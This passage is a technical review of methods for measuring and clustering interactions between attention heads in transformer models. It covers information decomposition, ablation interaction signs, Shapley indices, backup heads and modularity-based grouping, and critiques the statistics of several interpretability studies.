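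The third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. On natural text, its coupling groups agreed with the labels at 0.006 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while Pythia 1B reached 0.350. Xu suspected that texts with different routing had been averaged together, and split them into four sets by routing. In one set, of 637 texts, agreement rose to 0.191. The best set in each of ten random splits averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191. This suggests that pooling different kinds of text can hide coupling, but the evidence is weak. The random sets were smaller, averaging 500 texts, and with so many heads as predictors, each regression has only two or three texts per coefficient. The heads identified this way also failed Xu's ablation test.

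### Information decomposition over time

The measures so far cannot distinguish two heads that supply the same information from two that supply something only together. Partial information decomposition is meant to do this. It takes two sources, X₁ and X₂, and splits what they reveal about a target Y into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the equations, which amount to

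- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn
- I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁
- I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

If two independent heads are each on half the time, and Y is on exactly when one head is on and the other is off, then neither head alone gives any information about Y, and all the information is synergy. In general, there are three equations for four unknowns, so one of the four parts must be defined separately. A common choice is to define redundancy as the minimum mutual information, Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}. Riedl and Rosas describe this as standard for normally distributed data and as an upper bound on redundancy for other data. Because Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red, overestimating redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount.

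For heads, researchers use a version called integrated information decomposition, which tracks information over time. The target is the two heads' joint state one step later, and the method sorts information by how it is distributed between the heads at each step. Persistent synergy is information available only from both heads together at both steps, and persistent redundancy is information available from either head alone at both steps.

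Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The models generated 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector (its L2 norm) at every token. They averaged each head's persistent synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers were mostly redundant.

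Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, built on this work but subtracted the scores themselves:

score(i) = average over all other heads j of [persistent synergy(i,j) − persistent redundancy(i,j)].

They call the two parts composition and preservation. Their data came from answers to only ten GSM8K questions, but each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens long and gave one value per head per token. They standardised each series and used an estimator that assumes normally distributed data. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The peak came earlier in the 4B version and was broader in the 14B version. In Llama-3.1-8B, high- and low-scoring heads alternated across the intermediate layers, and Gemma 3 12B had a broad, noisy profile. High scores tended to lie away from the outermost layers in all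 five models, but the models did not share a common peak.

Two heads can get a high score without interacting. Suppose two heads are independent, and the current output length of each provides m nats of information about its own next value. Each head alone then provides m nats about their joint future, and together they provide 2m. The minimum rule therefore counts m nats as redundant and m as synergistic, even though the heads are independent. Applying the same rule at both time steps, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives a persistent redundancy of zero and a persistent synergy of 2m, which is about 1.02 nats if each series has a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous value. Two identical heads would instead get a persistent synergy of zero and a persistent redundancy of m.

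A head can score high simply because its output length changes smoothly and independently of other heads. A shared cause lowers the score. If two heads both write more strongly throughout a calculation, their common rise and fall counts as redundancy. A suitable null distribution would pair one head's series with the other head's series from a different question, which keeps each head's predictability but breaks any link between them.

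Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded quantity is also crude, since two heads can write opposite vectors of the same length. Riedl and Rosas add that the findings about heads concern only pairs. A full decomposition is intractable with six or more sources, and the theory does not determine which parts, target, time step or redundancy formula to use.

Both teams then intervened on the heads. Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, sparing the first and last layers, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they started with the highest-scoring heads, less with random heads, and least with the lowest-scoring ones. In the other models, removing the highest-scoring heads first also reduced accuracy more than removing the lowest-scoring first, and typically more than random removal. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added noise to the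 most synergistic quarter of heads, which reduced accuracy on a maths benchmark more than adding it to redundant or random heads. They also trained half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and training the more synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. They found no such difference with supervised fine-tuning.

The high-scoring heads clearly matter, but perhaps only because they cluster in the middle layers. Neither team matched its random heads by layer. When Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers, without using the head scores, skipping the middle ones again tended to disturb later computation the most.

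## Measuring coupling by removing heads

Activity measures cannot show whether a model needs one head when another is missing. To test this, experimenters run the model on the same texts under four conditions: intact, without head i, without head j, and without both. If removing both does as much damage as the two single removals added together, the heads contribute independently on the chosen measure. Any difference is an interaction. Its sign is easy to misread, and some published studies interpret it backwards.

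### Two measures with opposite signs

Write v(ij) for the model's performance with both heads working, v(i) and v(j) for its performance with only one of them, and v(none) for its performance with neither. The Harsanyi dividend of the pair is

w(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none).

This is what the two heads add together, beyond what each adds alone. Ablation studies usually report damage instead. Removing i costs D(i) = v(ij) − v(j), removing j costs D(j) = v(ij) − v(i), and removing both costs D(ij) = v(ij) − v(none). The excess damage is then

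D(ij) − D(i) − D(j) = v(i) + v(j) − v(ij) − v(none),

which is the dividend with its sign reversed, provided the rest of the model is in the same state for both calculations. Four invented pairs show what this means.

| Pair | v(none) | v(i) | v(j) | v(ij) | Dividend | D(i) | D(j) | D(ij) | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each adds a half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
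| Substitutes: either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Chain: the job takes both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Canceller: j undoes the work of i | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

When two heads are substitutes, removing one does no harm because the other takes over, so damage appears only when both are removed. In a chain, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that reads its output, removing either head stops the chain from working. Adding the damage from the two single removals therefore counts the same loss twice, and the excess of the joint damage over this sum is negative.

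A negative excess doesn't show redundancy by itself, and in the simplest cases it suggests the opposite. Two heads are redundant if the model can do without either one, but this double counting happens because the same result depends on both. Some researchers still take a negative excess as a sign of redundancy, probably because the two damages overlap. A negative excess can also come from a limit on how far the score can fall. If removing either head alone lowers the score by 0.7, but the score can only fall by 1, the excess is −0.4 whatever the heads do.

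A positive excess doesn't prove redundancy either, because the canceller has the same dividend and excess as the substitutes. Single removals distinguish the two cases, since removing a substitute changes nothing while removing the canceller improves performance. A study should therefore report all four values.

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) use the convention that a negative excess means redundancy. They ablated attention heads and a set of MLP neurons, separately and together, in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, and measured the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor. Removing the heads lowered this gap by 5.557, removing the neurons lowered it by 2.071, and removing both lowered it by 5.822, which is 1.806 less than the sum. Removing the neurons therefore lowered the gap by only 0.265 once the heads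 were gone, compared with 2.071 when the heads were intact. A substitute should matter more after its partner is removed, so these numbers fit a chain or a floor better than redundancy. Shreyas and colleagues note that they took the measurement only once.

### The jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026) use the same convention in a particle physics study, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. Its main layers have 16 attention heads. They zero-ablated heads and recorded how far the gap between the two classes' logits fell on top-quark jets. They then tested all 15 pairs among the six most important heads.

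For heads L0H1 and L0H2 (layer 0, heads 1 and 2), the joint damage was 0.732 and the single damages summed to 2.244. Rai and Ganguly interpret the excess of −1.512 as strong redundancy, and point out that the two heads' average outputs are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. However, if the heads were pure substitutes, the joint damage would be larger than either single damage, and if they formed a pure chain, it would equal each of them. The negative excess suggests a chain rather than redundancy, but the joint damage is too small for a pure chain. The single damages average 1.122, so removing both heads did less harm than removing the more important one alone.

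The published sums make it possible to work out the single damages. L0H1 and L0H2 sum to 2.244, L0H1 and L1H0 to 2.250, and L0H2 and L1H0 to 1.469. L0H1 alone must therefore cost (2.244 + 2.250 − 1.469)/2, or about 1.513, which leaves about 0.732 for L0H2. That is exactly the joint damage. The same calculation for other pairs gives this:

| Pair | Single damages, derived | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
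| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.513 and 0.732 | 0.732 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.499 and 0.738 | 0.738 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.499 and 0.638 | 0.638 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.738 and 0.638 | 0.638 |
| L0H1 and L1H3 | 1.513 and 1.499 | 2.570 |

In all four pairs from the same layer, the reported damage from removing both heads equals the damage from removing only the less important one, to within rounding. This is not true of any of the 11 pairs from different layers. The most likely explanation is a programming error that left only one head switched off when both were in the same layer, perhaps because the second setting overwrote the first. If so, the strongest "redundancies" in the study are artefacts. L0H1 and L0H2 may still be redundant, but testing this would require removing both at once.

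The pairs from different layers look more reliable. The damage from removing L1H3 was 1.499 with L0H1 in place and 1.058 without it, and the excess was negative for all four pairs of L0H1 with a later head. A partial chain fits these results better than Rai and Ganguly's suggestion that the rest of the circuit partly compensates for the loss of L0H1, because a compensating head should become more important, and L1H3 became less important. A partial chain also agrees with their path patching, in which L0H1 had a stronger effect on these four later heads than any other head.

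### The rest of the model and the choice of scale

Pairwise ablation normally leaves all the other heads working, whereas the dividend of a pair in game theory is calculated with all the other players absent. The two measures can therefore give different results. Suppose any one of three heads can do a job. With the third head present, removing the other two does nothing, so the excess damage is zero. With the third head absent, the other two are perfect substitutes and their dividend is −1. If the job instead needs all three heads, any two form a chain when the third is present and show no interaction when it is absent.

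The Shapley interaction index deals with this by averaging. For a set C of other working heads, called the context, it takes the same difference as before,

Δᵢⱼ(C) = v(C with i and j) − v(C with i) − v(C with j) + v(C),

and averages it over contexts. The weights amount to first picking a context size at random, from no other heads to all of them, and then picking a random set of that size. A positive index means that the two heads are usually worth more together than separately, and a negative index means that they are usually worth less. For the three-head chain, each pair gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

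The index requires much more computation than pairwise ablation. Each setting in this table is one combination of working and ablated heads, and the experimenter has to run the model on the whole set of test texts for each one.

| Measure | Settings for n heads | n = 10 | n = 144 (GPT-2 small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in one fixed context | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 56 | 10,441 |
| All pairs, 100 random contexts each | up to 400 × n(n − 1)/2 | – | about 4.1 million |
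| All pairs, exact Shapley index | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

When contexts are sampled, it is better to use the same ones for all four terms of the difference. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten heads of GPT-2 small. Sharing contexts reduced the variance of the estimate by a median factor of 886 compared with drawing separate contexts for each term, using the same number of evaluations.

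Averaging also loses information. Aghilar and colleagues analyse a task in which the answer is whether an odd number of three random bits are on. Knowing two of the bits is no better than knowing none, so the only interaction is among all three. But the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a value of +1/4 or −1/4, which is the three-way effect of 1/2 averaged over the two possible contexts. Related indices, such as Shapley-Taylor, give each pair zero. A pair's nonzero index may therefore come from an interaction among a larger group, and a pair may be part of such an interaction even if its index is zero.

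The result also depends on the unit used to measure performance. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two heads each add 2 to the logit of the correct one, whether or not the other head is present. Their dividend is zero when measured in logits. If the logits start out equal, the probability of the correct answer is 50% with neither head, 88% with one and 98% with both. The dividend in probability is −0.28, so the heads look like substitutes. If the correct answer starts 4 logits behind, the probabilities are 2%, 12% and 50%, and the dividend is +0.28. Logit differences avoid this problem for heads that write directly to the output, but not for heads that affect the output through a later softmax or MLP.

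A counting task shows how much the scale can matter for larger groups of heads. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how Anthropic's Haiku model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, while 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The additional heads raise the explained variance by only four percentage points, but they remove more than half of the remaining error. The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a straight line, and the sum of these outputs traces the curve that represents the count, so the heads cooperate even though their outputs simply add up. The analysis reads the count from the heads' outputs without removing any heads, so it doesn't show how much removing them would harm the model's own predictions.

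Heads with similar attention patterns do not necessarily combine additively. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes second-layer heads that attend to the same places on average but differ on individual sequences. It presents preliminary evidence that their effects are not additive, whereas earlier work found additive heads.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads

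Ten heads are few enough to test every context. Aghilar and colleagues chose three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes of the IOI circuit. They mean-ablated every subset of these heads and measured the logit difference between the two names on 30 prompts. They repeated this with five different draws of prompts. The whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

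Each pair has 256 contexts, one for every subset of the other eight heads. Aghilar and colleagues report two extremes across these contexts rather than an average. The synergy of a pair is the largest positive value of Δᵢⱼ(C) in any context, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative value, so a pair can have both. The table gives the average synergy and redundancy for several kinds of pair.

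| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token and induction | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| S-inhibition and name-mover | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |

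Much of this agrees with earlier results from path patching. The links from the previous-token head to the induction head, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads, all have the sign expected of a chain. The induction and duplicate-token heads, which give the same signal, appear as substitutes, with a synergy minus redundancy of −0.226. The link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers is just as well established, but its synergy and redundancy are nearly equal.

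Induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3 have a synergy minus redundancy of +0.193, which is positive, as we would expect from the circuit. Aghilar and colleagues call this the strongest synergy of any pair, but that can't be right. They report an average of 0.380 over the four pairs that combine an induction head with an S-inhibition head, so at least one pair must score 0.380 or more.

The paper also interprets the S-inhibition heads inconsistently. The main text describes pairs of these heads as mildly synergistic, which matches the averages of 0.200 and 0.039. But a table caption says that pairs with the same role are mostly redundant, and the appendix says the results confirm this prediction. The results don't confirm it for either the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. When the team extended the analysis to 26 heads, the S-inhibition pairs had a synergy of 0.148 and a redundancy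 of 0.158, so it is still unclear whether these heads mainly cooperate or replace one another.

Heads can also show synergy while doing the same job. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' attention scores, which pass through a softmax. Two equal changes to a score can have a larger or smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects, depending on where the score starts, as in the probability example above. A positive value for two S-inhibition heads therefore needn't mean that each supplies something the other lacks.

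Taking extremes makes a pair's score harder to interpret, since a single unusual context can determine it. The largest value also tends to grow with the number of contexts. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The larger experiment illustrates the canceller problem with pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head. Their average synergy minus redundancy was −0.877, which Aghilar and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Negative name mover 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.052 when the other 25 heads were ablated, but lowered it by 2.016 in its worst context. A plausible explanation is that, without the S-inhibition heads, the head often attends to the wrong name, and lowering that name's score raises the logit difference. When the S-inhibition heads direct its attention to the correct name, it lowers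 that name's score instead. This would be interference rather than redundancy, because neither head performs the other's function.

The name movers show a milder version of the same dependence, since they are of little use until other heads have steered their attention. With the other nine heads ablated, name mover 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.235, while in its best context it raised the difference by 0.783.

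### Self-repair and backup heads

Self-repair, in which a model compensates for a missing component, is a real example of the substitutes in the toy example. The standard case is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits McGrath and colleagues' 2023 work on the "hydra effect" as an early study of self-repair in language models. In the 2026 paper's own test on GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to that gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, the positive excess one would expect from substitutes.

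Pairwise ablation can easily miss such a relationship. If an experimenter removes one name mover and one backup, two name movers and seven backups remain, and the excess damage may be close to zero. Testing every combination of the 11 heads would reveal the relationship, but the experimenter would first have to know which heads to test.

Gong and colleagues start from a known set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and search for their backups as follows:

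1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate each candidate again, with the primary set still missing, and record the change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it:

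E(z) = Σₜ pₜ(zₜ − z̄)², where z̄ = Σₜ pₜzₜ,

averaged over positions and texts. Here zₜ is the change in the logit of token t. Subtracting z̄ ensures that raising all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities as they were, counts as no change. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method takes 284 settings, compared with 10,441 for all pairs.

With a single primary head, the change in a candidate's effect between steps 1 and 3 equals the pair's excess damage, calculated for every logit at once. With three primary heads, the change is the sum of seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. This sum includes the groups that pairwise ablation misses, but it doesn't show which of the seven interactions matter. The score also ignores direction because it compares squared sizes, so a head that starts to do harm once the name movers are removed can score as high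 as one that repairs the loss.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the eight documented backup heads appear near the top of the ranking. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a head chosen at random from the rest, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
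| Similar activity on the same texts | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the gap between the names | 0.971 |

Measuring the effect both before and after removal helps, but which heads are removed also matters. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the model's behaviour and output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

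With only eight backups among the 141 candidates, a ranking can have an AUC of 0.941 and still place many other heads near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557. The labels are also not independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and checking which heads then affected the output. The best ranking in the table comes from the method closest to that procedure, and that method works only when the experimenter knows the correct and incorrect answers.

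Freezing heads gives better evidence of repair. The team removed the name movers but held selected heads at the outputs they had produced in the intact model, so that these heads could not react to the loss. Freezing the documented backups reduced the gap between the names by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely. The highest-ranked heads therefore respond to the loss in a way that helps the model.

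It is less certain that the top eight heads have the same function as the documented backups. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers along with the top eight heads, then compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The gap between the names differed by 0.99 between the two ablations, which they describe as a close match. But the original gap was only 2.57, and random heads gave a difference of 1.24. The full output distributions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads. The heads with the most similar activity did much worse than the top eight on both comparisons, although they had nearly the same AUC. Selecting heads by similar activity therefore found many of the labelled heads, but it was a poor predictor of the effect of removing the selected group.

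Layer normalisation can cause part of what looks like self-repair, because it rescales the residual stream when a head's output is missing, which changes the effect of every other head. To check this, the team held the scaling factors at their original values. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in effect and the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests using name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads as the primary sets, and compared each head's score with how much the repair shrank when that head was frozen. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.123. They also used the method to select induction heads in eight other models. Adding these heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models,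 but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

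## Sorting heads into groups

Weights, activity and ablation can each give a table with one or more scores for every pair of heads. A clustering algorithm turns such a table into a partition, which assigns each head to exactly one group. Before running the algorithm, the researcher has to decide how to treat the direction and sign of the scores and whether to keep the weak ones. Many algorithms also require the number of groups as an input.

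### Direction and sign

Most clustering algorithms need a single non-negative number for each pair of heads. The coupling coefficient runs from an earlier head to a later one and has three values, one each for the later head's queries, keys and values. Wang ignores the direction, links two heads if at least one of the three values is exceptionally high, and weights the link from 1 to 3 by how many are. The Ising couplings that Xu fitted to head activity can be negative. Xu clusters their absolute values, so strongly opposed heads are as likely to share a group as heads that focus on the same texts.

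Absolute values make sense for finding all the heads involved in a task, including any that counteract the others, but they are a poor choice for finding heads with the same function. *ADAG* (2026), which groups a model's internal features rather than its heads, keeps features with opposing effects on the output in separate groups, because features with similar inputs often have opposing effects. The name movers and negative name movers of the IOI circuit are heads with similar inputs and opposing effects. With ablation scores, absolute values would also put substitutes and chains in the same group.

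Wang instead counts only high scores, which also loses information. In GPT-2 small, 34% of head pairs couple through the later head's keys significantly less than randomly oriented heads (heads that read and write in random directions) would. Wang calls these pairs avoidant, but in the resulting graph they look the same as pairs with no notable coupling.

### Selecting edges

In network terms, the heads are nodes and the scores kept for the analysis are edges. Xu keeps all the scores, which avoids an arbitrary threshold but lets thousands of small, noisy values influence the groups. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), which clusters co-activation in mixture-of-experts models, keeps the strongest 10% of edges and repeats the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20%. This method is simple, but it would keep the same share of edges even if the data were random.

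Wang instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those kept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the candidate edges into 33 sets by route (queries, keys or values) and by the number of layers between the two heads.
2. Convert each coefficient C into z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD), where the median is that of its set and MAD is the median distance from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the data are normally distributed.
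3. Convert z into a p-value, the probability that a standard normal variable would exceed it.
4. For each route, sort the m = 9,504 p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keep the first k edges.

GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate edges. Even if none of them were exceptional, a plain cut-off at p = 0.05 would accept about 1,426. Wang's procedure kept 1,051, of which at most about 53 should be false if its assumptions hold. Replacing the robust estimates in step 2 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation removes 61% of the edges, because the strongest scores inflate the estimated spread. With a different robust estimate, Wang kept 987 edges, 986 of which were among the original 1,051.

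A "false" edge here joins a pair of heads that is unexceptional among trained pairs at the same distance, though the two heads may still be connected. Wang chose this standard because 47% of head pairs are significantly above the level for randomly oriented heads, and a graph with nearly half of all possible edges would be of little use. Under this standard, a selected pair eleven layers apart may have a lower coefficient than a rejected pair in adjacent layers. The share of linked pairs rises from 6.4% for adjacent layers to 12.5% at a distance of eleven, but this shows only that long-range scores have more outliers.

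### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

Modularity measures how much of a graph's link weight falls inside groups, compared with what one would expect from how well connected the nodes are. For a partition into groups g,

Q = Σ_g [L_g/L − (d_g/2L)²],

where L is the total link weight, L_g is the link weight inside group g, and d_g is the sum of its members' link weights, counting links inside the group twice. The squared term is the share expected inside the group if the ends of all links were joined at random.

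Take two triangles joined by one edge, with seven links of weight 1. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its members' links sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The natural split therefore has Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Other partitions score lower:

| Partition of the six nodes | Links inside groups | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 6 of 7 | 0.357 |
| One triangle plus the nearest node of the other; the remaining two | 5 of 7 | 0.122 |
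| A single group | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Six groups of one | 0 of 7 | −0.173 |

The Louvain algorithm searches for a partition with high modularity. It starts with each node in its own group, goes through the nodes in random order, and moves each one to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most. When no move raises modularity, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process, until modularity stops rising. The researcher doesn't have to set the number of groups, but different seeds can produce different partitions because the seed determines the order of the nodes.

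Modularity is also biased against small groups in large graphs. Merging two groups raises modularity if the link weight between them exceeds d₁d₂/2L. For the two triangles, this threshold is 7 × 7/14 = 3.5, so merging them across their single link would lower modularity. If the same six nodes were an isolated part of a graph with 25 or more links, the threshold would be below 1 and merging the triangles would raise modularity. Louvain can therefore easily absorb a circuit of three or four heads into a larger group in a graph the size of Wang's. Raising the algorithm's resolution setting above its default of 1 favours smaller groups, but Wang used the default.

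### Why random graphs also score above zero

In a random graph, links fall unevenly by chance, and there are so many possible partitions that some of them fit this unevenness well. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, give the example of 200 nodes with a 2% chance of a link between any two. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups has about 8 links inside each group, but there is typically a division with about 36. They approximate the highest modularity of a random graph as

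Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S)(2/c)^(2/3),

where S is the number of nodes and c is the average number of links per node.

A modularity score therefore means little without a null distribution. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) counts a score as a sign of communities only if it is appreciably higher than in random graphs with the same size and expected number of links at each node. Comparing two graphs requires a null distribution for each, because denser random graphs score lower. Zhang and colleagues make such a comparison when they describe their network of redundant interactions between heads as more divided into communities than their network of synergistic ones, although they present this only as an auxiliary visualisation.

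### Five communities in GPT-2 small

Wang's 1,051 edges form 717 links between 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have no links. The Louvain algorithm divided the 133 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Modularity ranged from 0.264 to 0.285 over ten seeds.

Wang reports no comparison of these communities with rewired graphs. For a random graph with 133 nodes and an average of 10.8 links each, Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives a modularity of about 0.27, so the observed 0.283 is little or no evidence of community structure. The comparison is rough because Wang's links have weights, some heads have far more links than others, and heads in the same layer are never linked. A better test would repeatedly take two links between the same two layers and swap their endpoints in the later layer, which preserves the layer structure and each head's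 number of links. Running Louvain on many such graphs would show how often chance gives a modularity at least this high.

The evidence from stability is somewhat better. Wang compared partitions with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of heads that two partitions treat alike (together in both or apart in both) and rescales the count so that chance agreement averages 0 and identical partitions score 1. The first partition's agreement with the nine others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67, and nine of the ten partitions had five communities. Random graphs tend to have many different partitions with similar modularity, so partitions of a random graph would probably agree less, but confirming this would require the same comparison on the rewired graphs.

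Rerunning the algorithm on the same graph also does not reveal errors in the graph. *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes a stricter test, which alters some of the links and checks whether the groups remain. The 987-edge version of Wang's graph could serve as a first, mild test of this kind. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) instead runs Louvain 100 times, counts how often each pair of nodes shares a group, and clusters those counts. This makes the partition more reproducible, but the method would also produce a reproducible partition from a random graph.

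Wang calls the communities "vertical" because each spans at least eight of the twelve layers. This span is weak evidence about how the model works. Heads in the same layer are never linked, so a community within a single layer would have no internal links. A random set of 19 heads, the size of the smallest community, would also include heads from about ten layers on average.

The position of the known induction heads is more informative. All five fall in the community of 30 heads and stay together in all ten partitions. Five heads drawn at random from the 133 would land in the same community about 0.2% of the time. A stricter comparison would draw them from layers 5 to 7, where the induction heads are. Two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, join the induction heads with every seed, while 10.0 never does. The algorithm had no information about these functions, so the graph seems to contain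 some of the known structure, even though its modularity is unremarkable. *Statistical significance of communities in networks* (Lancichinetti, Radicchi and Ramasco, 2009) offers a test that suits this claim better than overall modularity, because it estimates the probability that a clustering algorithm would find a particular group in a random graph.

In larger models, the groups can be too large to be informative. The corresponding community in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and contains four of the five strongest induction heads. A random set of that size would contain at least four of them about 11% of the time, even without accounting for Wang's choice of the community with the most induction heads.

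### Spectral clustering and the number of groups

Spectral clustering works directly on a full table of scores. It looks for groups with a small normalised cut, which is the sum over groups of

(link weight leaving the group) / d_g.

For the two triangles this is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Moving one end node of the bridge to the other group raises it to 2/10 + 2/4 = 0.70. Dividing by d_g prevents the method from splitting off a single weakly connected head. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large tables, so the algorithm computes the k leading eigenvectors of the rescaled table, uses each head's k entries in them as its coordinates, and groups heads with similar coordinates.

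The researcher has to choose the number of groups, k. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the method to correlations between 72 heads, measured on 50,000 images, and shows results for two and four groups.

Standard criteria for choosing the number of groups, k, often disagree. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clusters the heads of two protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text. One criterion, based on how compact the groups are, gave three groups for both models, while another gave a different number for each model. The study used three because clustering into two groups tended to merge heads that attend more to certain amino acids with heads that attend to fixed positions. This is a reasonable way to describe the heads, but the resulting groups aren't independent evidence that those two types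 exist.

Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 heads with the highest brain scores without setting the number of groups, k, in advance. They repeatedly merged the groups with the most similar attention profiles and stopped at an average distance of 0.5, where distance is one minus the correlation. The cut-off is still a choice, but they compared the groups with their novelty and repetition templates only afterwards, so the templates could not influence the grouping.

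### How Xu chose the groups

Xu used labels to choose the number of groups. The labels came from a separate test in which a head counts as a previous-token head, for instance, if it attends to the previous token at least 30 times as much as to other positions. Xu ran spectral clustering with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 groups and kept the number whose groups agreed best with these labels on the adjusted Rand index, so the reported agreement is the best of five attempts. The chosen number was 10 on synthetic text and 12 on natural text for OLMo 1B, and 6 and 8 respectively for Pythia 1B.

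Xu then chose one group per experiment to test by ablation, using the product of three numbers: purity, isolation and a factor for size. Purity is the share of the group's labelled heads that have its most common label. Isolation is the average coupling strength inside the group divided by that between the group and the remaining heads. Two details weaken this score:

- Purity ignores unlabelled heads. The group chosen for Pythia 1B on natural text has nine heads, only one of which has a label, so its purity is 100% automatically.
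- Xu set the target size around the cleanest group in the study, which has five heads. The target for Pythia was 4 to 12 heads, but the group tested on synthetic text has 25.

Xu describes the method as unsupervised and notes that the clustering doesn't use the labels. That is true for any given number of groups, but the labels helped decide which of the five partitions to keep and which of its groups to ablate. The ablation results don't depend on the labels, so they can still show whether the chosen group matters to the model. But they don't show that someone without labels would have found that group, or that the other groups would have passed the same test. A fully unsupervised version would choose the number of groups by an internal criterion, such as stability, and ablate every group.

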